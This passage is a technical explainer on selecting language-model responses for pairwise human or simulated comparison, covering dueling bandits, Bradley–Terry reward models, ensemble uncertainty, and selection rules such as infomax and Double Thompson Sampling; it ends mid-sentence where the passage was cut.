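# Choosing the best language-model response by pairwise comparison: contextual dueling bandits and Double Thompson Sampling

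## Prompts as contexts, sampled responses as options, comparisons as feedback

A contextual dueling bandit is a mathematical model of learning from comparisons. In each round, an algorithm called the learner receives information about the situation, picks two of the available options, and receives a judge's preference between them. In the language-model version, the information is a prompt, the options are several responses the model has written to it, and the judge is a person or another model. Each comparison costs money or tries a user's patience, so a good learner needs few of them. Double Thompson Sampling is one rule for deciding which two responses to compare.

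### From a slot machine to a pair of responses

"Bandit" is short for "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown average payouts and can pull one arm at a time. Researchers call the options "arms" even when they are drugs or advertisements. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) describes the gambler's choice between pulling the arm that has paid best so far, to earn money now (exploitation), and pulling a less familiar one that may turn out to be better (exploration). A gambler who never explores can stay with a mediocre machine forever, but exploring all the time wastes coins on machines that are plainly bad.

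In a contextual bandit, the learner sees some information before it chooses an arm, such as a patient's age or a reader's history. The best arm varies with this context, so the learner needs a rule that assigns an arm to each context. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) compares the learner with the best fixed arm in a plain bandit, and with the best rule of this kind in a contextual one.

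In a dueling bandit, which Yue and Joachims introduced in 2009, the learner picks two arms and sees which one wins, but not the payout of either. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) defines the contextual version, in which the learner receives a context, selects two arms, and observes a 1 if the rater prefers the first and a 0 otherwise. The learner aims to find the best arm for each context.

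The step to language models is then mostly a change of names. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, treat the prompt as the context and the responses as the arms. The experiments of Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, run the full loop:

1. A prompt arrives, drawn at random from a collection. The learner has no say in it.
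2. The language model samples N responses, the pool. Here N was 100.
3. A selection rule picks two different responses from the pool.
4. A rater, in this case a simulated one, prefers one of the two.
5. The learner updates its reward model, a network that gives any prompt and response a score, and uses the new version to pick the next pairs.

Dwaracherla and colleagues updated after every 32 prompts, not after each one. The course slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, from Stanford, describe much the same loop with a live user as the rater. Systems that train on human feedback usually skip the third step and send two sampled responses straight to the rater, which Dwaracherla and colleagues call passive exploration. A pool of 100 responses contains 4,950 possible pairs, and the learner gets feedback on one of them.

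### Why raters compare instead of scoring

A comparison yields only one bit per question. A rater who scores both responses from 0 to 100 would seem to provide more information, since the scores also rank the responses.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested that argument and found that it fails for people. They ran seven tasks on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, with 100 subjects each, and randomly assigned each subject to give numbers or to compare pairs. They then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted errors. When subjects compared two distances between cities, they chose the wrong one as longer 17% of the time; numerical estimates put the pair in the wrong order 46% of the time. Comparing was faster and had the lower error rate in all seven tasks, though for rating advertising taglines the difference was only 29%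 against 31%, and "error" there meant disagreement between subjects, since no right answer existed. Their explanation is that people do not compare two things by first scoring each. They still recommend comparisons only where the noise is low enough to make up for each answer containing less information.

A more recent experiment also used the same raters for both methods. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings by comparison and by rating, with five experts for each category of painting. Agreement between the experts' rankings was 0.795 from comparisons and 0.697 from ratings, where 1 means identical rankings. Comparisons still produced more agreement when the researchers equalised the number of judgments. But the comparisons gave only an order, so the researchers needed the ratings to place each painting on a five-point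 scale.

Chatbot answers are quite different from paintings and city distances, and practice with language models is messier than the theory. In *Command A* (2025), a report on a model from the company Cohere, annotators see one prompt and two completions, score each completion from 1 to 5, and then state a preference.

Comparisons also don't record how much each prompt matters, and a proof in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) relies on this omission. Suppose one model is better at medical questions and another at limericks. Two people can agree on the better response to every prompt, and so give identical comparisons, but still disagree about which model they would rather have. The omission doesn't affect the choice among responses to one prompt, but it matters when someone averages results over many prompts.

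### From preferences to rewards

To learn from duels, the learner needs an assumption that connects a preference to some underlying quality. Write $r^*(x, y)$ for the true reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$, a number that the learner never observes. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the chance of a rater preferring $y$ to $y'$ is

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y) - r^*(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

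where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If the first response has reward 2.0 and the second 1.0, the gap is 1.0 and the rater prefers the first 73% of the time. More than one duel in four therefore goes to the worse response. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Rewards of 12.0 and 11.0 would also give 73%, because the formula uses only the difference between them. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which traces the model back to Zermelo's 1929 work on playing strength, notes that comparisons can determine the rewards only up to an added constant. With language models, both responses in a duel answer the same prompt, so one could even add a different constant for each prompt without changing any prediction. A reward of 2.0 on one prompt and 1.0 on another is therefore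 no evidence that the first response is better.

The curve also flattens at the ends. Widening the gap from 0 to 1 raises the preference probability by 23 percentage points, but widening it from 5 to 6 adds less than half a point. The outcome of a duel between an excellent response and a very poor one is nearly certain, so the learner gets little information from it.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the Bradley–Terry formula from raters who each have a fixed bias for or against each response and always pick the response whose reward plus bias is higher. The randomness comes from drawing a rater from the population, and the formula results if the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution. It also results if the raters agree on the rewards but their judgment varies from one duel to the next. The 27% of choices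 that favor the worse response may therefore come from a consistent minority with different tastes or from errors in judgment, and a learner that fits one reward function treats both as noise.

There may be no true reward to estimate. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question whether a numeric reward that nobody observes directly means anything beyond the order it puts responses in. And no set of scores can reproduce cyclic preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

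### Why learning has to carry over between prompts

The learner's estimate of $r^*$ is its reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the usual construction: take a pretrained language model, remove the part that predicts the next word, and attach a layer that outputs a single number. Dwaracherla and colleagues left the language model itself untouched and trained a small network on top of its internal representation of the prompt and response. Training minimises a loss that, for a duel with winner $y^+$ and loser $y^-$, equals

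$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+) - r_\phi(x,y^-)\big),$$

with $r_\phi$ the reward model and $\phi$ its adjustable parameters. Suppose the model gives two responses 2.0 and 1.0. If the rater prefers the first, the loss is 0.31. If the rater prefers the second, it is 1.31, and the correction to the gap between the scores is nearly three times as strong as after the expected result.

A network is used to score responses because there are too few comparisons to estimate each response's score separately. Older dueling-bandit algorithms estimate how often one arm beats another from the share of their past duels that it won. This works when the same arms are compared repeatedly, as in the public chatbot arena that Sun and colleagues describe. Its arms are 130 language models, and people had supplied more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 for each model. When the arms are individual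 responses, each one typically takes part in only one duel. The data then contain half as many comparisons as responses, but the number needed to estimate a separate score for each of $n$ items grows at least as fast as $n \log n$.

So the learner has to use features that responses to different prompts have in common. If raters have tended to favour responses that answer the question in the first sentence, a reward model can give such a response a higher score on a new prompt. Similarly, Fang and colleagues point out that one shared reward function allows predictions for prompts and responses outside the data.

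Nearly all of a duel's value lies in what the learner can infer from it about other prompts, because the pool of responses it came from is usually gone by the time the learner has updated. The result also depends on the quality of the features. If the representation does not distinguish two responses, the learner gives them the same score, however strongly raters prefer one of them.

### Regret, and two different goals

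The standard measure of cost in a bandit problem is regret: how much worse the learner's choices were than the best choice available. A duel involves two responses, and the usual definition averages them:

$$R_t = r^*(x_t, y_t^*) - \frac{r^*(x_t, y_t) + r^*(x_t, y_t')}{2},$$

where $y_t^*$ is the best response to the prompt in round $t$. If the best response has reward 2.0 and the learner compares responses with rewards 1.0 and 0.5, the regret is 2.0 − 0.75 = 1.25. The reason for averaging is plain in *Utility-based Dueling Bandits as a Partial Monitoring Game* (2015), where the learner sees only who won but receives the average of what the two arms are worth. A gentler version, weak regret, counts only the better of the two and gives 1.0 for the same duel.

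Regret figures from different papers may not be directly comparable, because some measure regret in preference probabilities. Liu and colleagues first define it as the chance that the best response beats the first one shown, plus the chance that it beats the second, minus 1. In the example, that is 0.73 + 0.82 − 1, or about 0.55.

Cumulative regret is the sum of the regret over all rounds. Theorists look for algorithms whose cumulative regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average per round shrinks towards zero. If the total grows as the square root of the number of rounds, the average after 10,000 rounds is a tenth of what it was after 100. In *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) proved a regret bound for rewards that follow the Bradley–Terry model. They concluded from it that learning from preferences, with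 only a single bit of feedback per comparison, is as statistically efficient as learning from rewards observed directly.

Average regret is zero only when both responses are as good as the best one. In the classical setting, a learner achieves this by comparing the best arm with itself, but as Busa-Fekete and colleagues remark, it has then in effect stopped gathering information. A system that must show two different responses cannot compare a response with itself. If the best response in the pool has reward 2.0 and the runner-up 1.8, every duel from that pool has an average regret of at least 0.1.

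Whether regret is the right thing to minimise depends on who reads the responses, and Liu and colleagues distinguish two situations. When ChatGPT shows a user two answers and asks which is better, the user came for help, so both answers ought to be good and low cumulative regret is the sensible goal. A paid rater has no stake in the quality of the responses, and the company pays the same for a duel between two poor responses as for one between two good ones. The company wants the best final system for the fewest duels, a goal called best-response identification. Because each prompt has a new pool of responses, this goal means learning a reward function that chooses well on future prompts rather than finding one winning arm.

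The goals can favour different pairs. Suppose a pool contains two safe responses that the learner already knows to be good, and two in an unfamiliar style that are probably worse. Comparing the safe pair adds little regret but provides little information. Comparing the unfamiliar pair means showing someone two responses that are probably worse, but the result may resolve an uncertainty that affects hundreds of later prompts. A rule that does well on one goal may not do well on the other. Liu and colleagues make this criticism of Dwaracherla and colleagues, who used Double Thompson Sampling, a rule designed for low cumulative regret, and then judged it by the quality of the responses that the trained system chose.

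### Best-of-N and the limit of the pool

The simplest way to use the trained reward model is best-of-N, which means sampling N responses to a new prompt, scoring them all and returning the one with the highest score. Dwaracherla and colleagues evaluated their learners this way. For each test prompt, a simulated rater compared the learner's choice with one ordinary response from the same language model, and the win rate was the average probability that the rater preferred the learner's choice. When raters give verdicts and can declare a tie, *Command A* counts each tie as half a win, so 50 wins, 20 ties and 30 losses make a win rate of 60%.

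Best-of-N uses only the order of the reward model's scores, so it is unaffected by the constants that the Bradley–Terry model leaves undetermined. But it is sensitive to errors at the top of that order. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, applied it to school mathematics problems with an imperfect reward model. As N grew, accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the predicted reward kept rising. A larger pool contains more good responses but also more responses whose scores are too high, and best-of-N returns whichever response scores highest. Huang and colleagues proved that this can make best-of-N worse than other methods in expected reward. Sriraman and Block answer that it is optimal when performance is measured by win rate and N is properly tuned, though they agree that N can be too large.

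N can also be too small for the pool to contain an excellent response, and choosing pairs well can't fix that. Dwaracherla and colleagues imagine a model that produces millions of ideas, one of them ingenious. People who could never have thought of it might still recognise it, since judging is easier than writing, and enough feedback could identify it. But the idea has to be in the pool. If a model writes an excellent response once in 100 attempts, a pool of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one. If it writes one only once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 1%.

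Regret therefore depends on whether $y_t^*$ is the best response in the pool or the best possible response. Suppose the first has reward 2.0 and the second has reward 3.5. A learner that always returns the pool's best response has no regret by the first standard and 1.5 per prompt by the second. Verma and colleagues take the maximum reward over the arms available in that round, while Liu and colleagues take it over all possible responses.

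Huang and colleagues put a number on the combined effect of a rare good response and a faulty reward model. Their coverage coefficient $C$ measures how seldom the language model writes what a better system would write; if the better system always gives one particular response, and the language model produces it 1% of the time, $C$ is 100. For any selection method there are cases in which its expected reward falls short of the better system's by at least

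$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C \cdot \varepsilon^2},$$

where $\varepsilon^2$ is the reward model's average squared error on the language model's own responses. With $C = 100$ and a typical error of 0.1, the shortfall is 0.25. More informative duels can reduce $\varepsilon$. They leave $C$ alone as long as every pool comes from the same fixed model, which Liu and colleagues regard as a serious weakness of most earlier work on choosing comparisons. Their own system trains the language model along with the reward model, so that later pools come from a better writer.

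## How a reward model represents its own uncertainty

To choose informative duels, a learner has to know where its reward model is unreliable, but an ordinary reward model outputs only one score per response. A low score may mean that the response resembles many that have lost duels. The response may also be unlike anything compared so far, in which case the score mostly reflects how the network happens to extrapolate. A learner that has only the score will pass over both kinds of response, even if an unfamiliar one is the best in the pool.

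### Lack of data and disagreement among raters

A reward model may predict 50% for either of two reasons. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen et al., 2021) gives the example of a drawing that might be a rabbit or a duck. A network that gives each label 50% may have learned that people are split over the drawing, or it may have had too little training to tell. Predicting two people's labels for the same drawing distinguishes these cases. If people are split, the first label doesn't help predict the second, and each of the four combinations has a probability of 25%. If everyone would give the same label but the network doesn't know which, "rabbit, rabbit" and "duck, duck" each have a probability of 50%, and a single label resolves the uncertainty. Duels are only worth running to reduce this second kind of uncertainty, which is called epistemic.

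In the simulator that Dwaracherla and colleagues used, two answers to the same duel agreed only 62% of the time on average, about as often as they would if every duel split raters 75–25. They attribute most of this disagreement to differences between raters, reasoning that one person would rarely answer the same question inconsistently. A learner that pursued every unpredictable duel would use many of its comparisons on pairs that people will always disagree about.

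*RewardUQ* (Yang, Stante and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of ways to estimate reward uncertainty, mentions several systems that treat a small gap between two scores as a sign of uncertainty. But a small gap may also mean that the learner has plenty of evidence that the two responses are about equally good.

### An ensemble of small networks

The most common remedy is to train several reward models and look at where they disagree. Each one is called a particle. Dwaracherla and colleagues built theirs as follows:

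1. A language model, Gemini Nano, reads the prompt and the response. Its last layer produces an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text. Training never changes this part.
2. Ten small networks take the embedding as input, and each outputs a reward. Each network has two hidden layers of 128 units and its own random starting weights.
3. Training fits all ten to the same duels and pulls each one back towards its own starting weights.
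4. The spread of the ten predictions measures the epistemic uncertainty.

The language model is by far the largest component, but it has to process each response only once for all ten networks. For particle $k$, with weights $\phi_k$ and starting weights $\tilde\phi_k$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_k = \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} -\log \sigma\big(r_{\phi_k}(x,y^+) - r_{\phi_k}(x,y^-)\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert \phi_k - \tilde\phi_k \rVert^2 .$$

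The first term is the usual loss of a reward model, summed over the duels. The second grows as the weights move away from where they started, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. (Dwaracherla and colleagues write the distance without the square; later papers square it.)

The pull keeps the particles different where the duels provide no evidence. Suppose the embedding had just two features: whether a response answers the question in its first sentence, and whether it takes the form of a dialogue. A particle's reward is a weighted sum of the two. If no duel so far has included a dialogue, then after enough duels every particle has nearly the same first weight, say 1.2. Only the pull acts on the second weight, so each particle keeps its starting value, say −0.8, 0.1 and 0.9 for three particles. The particles therefore give similar rewards to ordinary responses but differ on dialogues, as they should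 without evidence. The more common penalty pulls all weights towards zero. Under that penalty, all three particles would give dialogues a weight of zero and so predict, without evidence, that the format makes no difference.

Random starting weights may not be enough without the pull. In *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) proved that in linear regression, ensemble members trained on an identical loss all reach the same solution, because the loss has a single minimum. A neural network's loss has many minima, so random starts produce some variety, and in their classification experiments an ensemble that relied on random starts alone did better than a single network. Giving each member its own random prior brought a further significant improvement.

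The pull represents prior beliefs, so it should matter less as evidence accumulates. In the 2024 system, $\lambda$ was inversely proportional to the number of duels collected, so it was 100 times smaller after 3,200 duels than after 32.

This approach has a Bayesian justification, but it is exact only in a simple case. An ideal Bayesian learner would have a posterior, which is a probability distribution over reward functions given its prior beliefs and the data. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that for a linear model with Gaussian noise, an ensemble member trained with a pull towards a random draw from the prior is an exact sample from the posterior, provided that it also trains on its own randomly perturbed copy of the data. Dwaracherla and colleagues left out the perturbation and fitted every member to the same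 duels. According to *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, leaving it out does little harm when the noise is equally strong everywhere and the priors are well tuned, but perturbing the data can help a lot when noise varies between inputs. Noise does vary between duels, since the result of a lopsided duel is almost certain and the result of a close one is nearly a coin flip, so perturbation may help reward models.

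Comparisons determine rewards only up to an added constant, so two particles can make the same prediction for every duel while their scores for the same response differ by 10. A learner that measured uncertainty by the spread of scores would count this difference as uncertainty, even though the particles agree on every duel. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a third term to the loss, the square of $r_{\phi_k}(x,y^+) + r_{\phi_k}(x,y^-)$, which keeps each particle's scores centred near zero. A learner that only compares scores from the same particle doesn't need this term, because the constant cancels.

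### The epistemic neural network

An ensemble is one case of what Osband, Wen and colleagues call an epistemic neural network. Such a network takes an extra input $z$, the epistemic index, drawn from a specified distribution, and its reward becomes $r(x, y \mid z)$. For an ensemble of ten particles, $z$ is a whole number drawn uniformly from 1 to 10, and it selects the particle.

For a fixed index $z$, the network is an ordinary reward model that ranks the whole pool. Changing $z$ may change the ranking, and the learner is uncertain where the ranking changes a lot. Double Thompson Sampling gets each plausible reward function it needs by drawing a $z$. In the system of Liu and colleagues, this means picking one of 20 small networks at random.

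The index can be a list of random numbers instead of a particle number. The epinet, also from *Epistemic Neural Networks*, feeds this list into a small network attached to a large one. On the image collection ImageNet, an epinet predicted sets of labels better than an ensemble of 100 full networks, with fewer parameters than two of those networks. The general form also covers dropout, which switches off random units in a network, and methods that sample weights directly, such as Langevin sampling and the Laplace approximation.

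A method can fit the form and still estimate uncertainty poorly. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proved that dropout at a fixed rate produces the same spread whether the network trains on one copy of a data set or a thousand, so a learner using it is as uncertain after a thousand identical observations as after one.

### Fixed prior networks

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger design, on a Gemma language model with nine billion parameters. Index 0 selects the best single estimate of the reward, which one network computes from the embedding. Indices 1 to 100 select particles. Each particle adds the outputs of two networks: a prior network, whose random weights never change, and a trained network, which the paper calls a differential network. Together, the extra components increase the parameter count by well under 5%.

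Each particle estimates reward by adding the output of a fixed prior network to that of a trained partner network. Suppose a familiar response deserves a reward of 1.0, and two prior networks output 0.7 and −0.4 for it. Training teaches their partners to output 0.3 and 1.4, so both particles arrive at 1.0. For a response unlike any in the data, training has not taught the partners to cancel the priors, so the particles disagree.

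For linear models, adding a fixed random function is equivalent to pulling the weights towards a random draw. The two methods differ for deep networks, and Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer found that the fixed function did significantly better in reinforcement learning tasks. They suggest two reasons. A deep network has far more weights than outputs, so it makes more sense to express prior beliefs about the outputs. Also, when the weights are pulled towards a random draw, the starting weights must both represent the prior and be a good place to begin training.

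It is less clear whether the same advantage holds for reward models. The 2024 and 2026 systems also differ in their language models, their rules for choosing pairs and whether the language model learns, so comparing their win rates doesn't isolate the effect of the prior networks. It is also not obvious that 100 particles are better than 10. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that improvements levelled off at around 10, but they tested this with Double Thompson Sampling on one collection of prompts.

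The newer design also partly unfreezes the language model. Each batch of duels first updates the single estimate together with the layers beneath it. The 100 trained networks then update one by one while those layers stay fixed. The embedding therefore improves over time, but all 100 networks share it.

### Testing the uncertainty

The standard score for a probabilistic prediction is log loss, $-\ln \hat{P}(c)$, where $\hat{P}(c)$ is the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. When it is computed one duel at a time, it is called marginal log loss. This score can't distinguish a model that doesn't know which response people prefer from one that predicts people will disagree. For example, suppose a single reward model predicts 50% for a duel, while half the particles in an ensemble predict 90% and half predict 10%. The ensemble's average is also 50%, so both have a marginal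 log loss of 0.69 whichever response wins.

Joint log loss scores several predictions together. The ensemble's probability for a series of outcomes $c_1, \dots, c_\tau$ is

$$\hat{P}(c_1,\dots,c_\tau) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\prod_{t=1}^{\tau}\hat{P}_k(c_t),$$

where $\hat{P}_k$ is the prediction of particle $k$. Each particle predicts the whole series before the average is taken over particles. Suppose ten raters answer the duel above and all prefer the first response. The single model gave this a probability of 1 in 1,024, for a loss of 6.9. The ensemble gave it 17%, for a loss of 1.7, because half of its particles expected nearly this result. If the raters split five to five instead, the single model's loss is still 6.9 but the ensemble's is 12.0. Joint log loss thus rewards an ensemble for uncertainty that data would resolve, and penalises it for treating a real split among raters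 as a gap in its knowledge.

Osband, Wen and colleagues proved that a network with a low marginal loss can still lead to decisions no better than random guessing, whereas a low joint loss guarantees nearly optimal decisions.

Joint loss requires a careful choice of duels. Ten duels drawn at random are usually so unrelated that the answer to one barely affects the prediction for the next, so the joint score adds almost nothing to the marginal one. In a simple simulated problem with five input dimensions, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning*, found that even 10,000 random inputs weren't enough for the best possible predictor to halve the loss of one that always answered 50%. Their solution, dyadic sampling, draws two inputs at random and then fills a batch of ten by picking repeatedly from those two. Repeating inputs tests whether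 the model would learn from the answers. Two are needed because, with only one, a model that treated all inputs as the same would get a perfect score. They acknowledge that a predictor could do well on this test and still do poorly on larger sets of inputs.

Dwaracherla and colleagues measured the marginal loss and dyadic joint loss of reward models trained on 40,000 duels. The single model and the ensemble had similar marginal losses, but the ensemble's dyadic joint loss was much lower. They call this a sanity check, and the conditions were fairly favourable because the simulator could supply the exact preference probability for every duel. Data sets of human choices often have just one answer per duel, which makes it hard to tell whether people are divided or clearly prefer one response.

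The same study traces one prompt through training. The simulator preferred one response to another 57.5% of the time. After 40,000 duels, a learner with a single reward model favoured the wrong response. The ensemble's average prediction for the preferred response also fell below 50% at some points, but its range of two standard deviations always extended above 50%, and the average ended above 50%. This is one selected example, and each learner had trained on the duels it selected.

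To test a reward model's uncertainty, *RewardUQ* gives each response an interval, the mean reward plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation, and counts a prediction as confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. A good model makes many confident predictions that are right and few that are wrong. Performance depended most on the size of the underlying language model and on which model training started from. Most earlier systems started from a general-purpose language model, and the results suggest that they would have done better with one already tuned to predict rewards.

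### What particles with a shared embedding cannot register

The language model matters so much because every particle depends on its embedding. Suppose two responses differ only in that one cites a real court case and the other an invented one, and their embeddings are nearly the same. Each particle then gives them almost equal rewards and predicts that each has about a 50% chance of being preferred. Since the particles agree, the measured epistemic uncertainty is close to zero, as it would be for a pair that raters find equally good. A learner that selects uncertain duels will avoid this one, although raters who checked the citation would all choose the same response. Adding particles doesn't help, because they would receive the same embeddings.

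In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) fine-tuned an ensemble of reward models from the same language model, so that only the final layer's starting weights differed. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, meaning that outcomes occurred about as often as predicted. But the spread between the members' predictions was only weakly correlated with the actual errors, and choosing comparisons by that spread worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they came from the same language model, and proposed training several language models instead.

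Dwaracherla and colleagues later succeeded with particles that all used the same frozen language model, so sharing one doesn't always make the method fail. Each of their particles was a whole small network pulled towards its own starting point, which may explain the different result. However, a learner can benefit from the uncertainty its particles capture and still miss whatever the embedding leaves out.

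Each particle can have its own LoRA adapters, which are small sets of adjustments to a shared language model. This takes fewer computing resources than using several language models, and it lets the particles differ in how they represent the text as well as in how they score it. Asghari and colleagues list modelling uncertainty deeper in the reward model among the improvements still to be made.

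## Rules for choosing which two responses to compare

An ensemble of ten reward models may rank the same pool in ten different ways, and the learner still has to choose a single pair from it. Researchers have used at least eight rules for this with language models. The rules can disagree even about a very small pool. Suppose a language model has written four responses to a prompt, and three equally plausible particles give them these rewards:

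| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 | −3.0 |
| Particle 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Particle 3 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Mean | 1.83 | 1.50 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Standard deviation | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0 | 2.00 |

A and B are both good, but A is better under some particles and B is better under others. C is mediocre under every particle. D is unlike anything in the data, so its reward could be almost anywhere from terrible to fairly good.

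### Random pairs and high predicted scores

Passive exploration makes no use of the reward model:

1. Sample a response from the language model.
2. Sample another, and repeat until the two differ.

If A, B, C and D are equally likely, each of the six pairs has a one-in-six chance of being chosen. The purpose is only to compare the model's typical responses. A response that the model writes once in 100 attempts will appear in about 2% of duels, however good it is. The other rules start from a larger pool, so they can select a rare response whenever the pool contains one.

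Boltzmann exploration favours responses with high predicted rewards. It needs only one reward model and no estimate of uncertainty:

1. Sample N responses and score each one.
2. Give each response the probability
$$q_n = \frac{\exp(r(x,y_n)/\tau)}{\sum_{m=1}^{N}\exp(r(x,y_m)/\tau)}.$$
3. Draw two different responses with these probabilities.

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the scores affect which responses are drawn. With the mean rewards as scores and a temperature of 0.5, the first draw selects A with probability 65%, B with 33%, C with 1.7% and D with 0.2%, and 94% of duels compare A with B. At a temperature of 10, all four probabilities lie between 21% and 28%, which is close to passive exploration. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of comparing the two highest-scoring responses approaches 1.

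Dwaracherla and colleagues also tried a variant that always includes the highest-scoring response and draws only the other response at random. They regard Boltzmann exploration as about the best a learner can do with a single reward model. The method is meant to compare responses that currently look good, and its random draws don't depend on what the learner is uncertain about.

### Infomax

Infomax looks for the pair whose preference probability is most uncertain:

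1. Sample N responses.
2. For every pair and every particle, compute the probability that a rater would prefer the first response.
3. Compute the variance of each pair's probability across the particles.
4. Compare the pair with the largest variance.

In symbols, the rule selects

$$\arg\max_{y,\,y'} \operatorname{Var}_z\Big[\sigma\big(r(x,y \mid z) - r(x,y' \mid z)\big)\Big],$$

where $z$ selects the particle. The six pairs in the example have these probabilities and variances:

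| Preference | Particle 1 | Particle 2 | Particle 3 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 62% | 38% | 73% | 0.033 |
| A over C | 88% | 82% | 88% | 0.001 |
| A over D | 99% | 62% | 95% | 0.041 |
| B over C | 82% | 88% | 73% | 0.006 |
| B over D | 99% | 73% | 88% | 0.017 |
| C over D | 95% | 27% | 73% | 0.122 |

Infomax therefore compares C with D. D's reward is just as uncertain in a duel with A, but A beats D under all three particles, and the logistic curve is so flat at high probabilities that a large change in D's reward changes the win probability less than it would against C. C's reward is close enough to D's that the particles disagree about which response is likely to win.

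The pseudocode in Dwaracherla and colleagues (2024) uses a different formula for the preference probability, $R/(R+R')$, where $R$ and $R'$ are the raw rewards. This is probably a misprint. For A against D under particle 1, it gives 2/(2 − 3) = −2, which is not a valid probability. The formula works if each reward is first exponentiated, as Asghari and colleagues do in their 2026 version. It then equals the logistic function of the gap, $R - R'$.

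In one example from Asghari and colleagues, the prompt asks whether a remark about getting water from food is positive or negative. Among sixteen responses, the rule selects the pair with the largest variance, "positive" and "Neutral." The pair with the smallest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a rater's choice between those would provide almost no information. These selections came from the reward model before it had trained on any duels.

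Infomax is meant for identifying the best response. Dwaracherla and colleagues point out a possible weakness even for that goal, because the rule may refine the estimate of a response that the learner already knows is a poor choice. C and D seem to be examples, since neither is best under any particle.

But the duel between C and D is useful for choosing between A and B. B is best only under particle 2, so the probability that B is best starts at 33%. Particle 2 is also the only one under which D would probably beat C. If C wins, Bayes' rule lowers this probability to 14%, and if D wins, it rises to 70%. A direct duel between A and B would move it only to 22% or 49%. The weakness is real when the uncertainty about poor responses is unrelated to the order of the good ones. For example, if D's reward depended on a feature that A, B and the good responses to other prompts all lacked, the duel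 would improve the reward model without improving any choice.

### Double Thompson Sampling

Thompson sampling, which dates from a 1933 paper by William Thompson, means drawing one plausible reward function at random and choosing the option that is best under it. Double TS does this for each side of a duel. Wu and Liu devised it in 2016 for a fixed set of options, and Dwaracherla and colleagues used this version for pools of responses:

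1. Sample N responses.
2. Draw a particle at random and take the response with the highest reward under it.
3. Draw a particle again, from the whole ensemble, and take the best response under that one.
4. If both draws gave the same response, repeat step 3. After K failed attempts, take a random response from the pool.

The two responses are

$$y = \arg\max_{n} r(x,y_n \mid z), \qquad y' = \arg\max_{n} r(x,y_n \mid z'),$$

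with $z$ and $z'$ drawn separately.

A is best under two of the three particles, so the first draw selects A with probability two-thirds and B with probability one-third. These are also their probabilities of being the best response, given what the learner knows. *Duel-Evolve* (2026), a paper on choosing responses at the time of use, defines double TS as two independent draws from the probability of being best. Redrawing ensures that the rule always compares A with B, whereas five duels in nine would otherwise match a response against itself.

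Redrawing has a large effect once the learner is nearly certain. If nine particles out of ten rank A first and one ranks B first, two independent draws produce A and B only 18% of the time, but redrawing produces that pair almost always. Dwaracherla and colleagues allowed 30 attempts, so if the first draw gives A, all 30 miss the particle that ranks B first about 4% of the time. If all ten particles rank A first, every attempt fails and A is paired with a random member of the pool. This is odd for a rule that otherwise chooses only responses that might be best, because the runner-up would usually be a better response to show.

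Double TS suits the goal of low regret because both responses it picks have some chance of being the best available. Dwaracherla and colleagues argue that it is also useful for learning, because it concentrates on comparisons that help identify the best response. This is plausible, but the rule considers only which response has the highest reward under each particle, not how large its lead is. Suppose the two best responses in a pool are "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", with rewards of 2.00 and 2.01 under half the particles and 2.01 and 2.00 under the rest. Double TS will compare them, even though each has about a 50% chance of being preferred under every particle. Infomax would give this pair a variance close to zero.

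Randomness helps when the learner collects duels in batches. The reward model stays the same until a batch ends, so infomax may choose many pairs that all test the same uncertainty. Double TS draws new particles for each prompt, so its batches are more varied.

### Thompson sampling with the most uncertain rival

Liu and colleagues combine the two approaches. They select one response by Thompson sampling and then look for the rival that would make the duel most informative:

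1. Sample N responses.
2. Draw a particle at random and take the best response under it, $y$.
3. For each other response in the pool, compute the variance across particles of the probability that a rater would prefer $y$.
4. Compare $y$ with the response that has the largest variance.

The rival is

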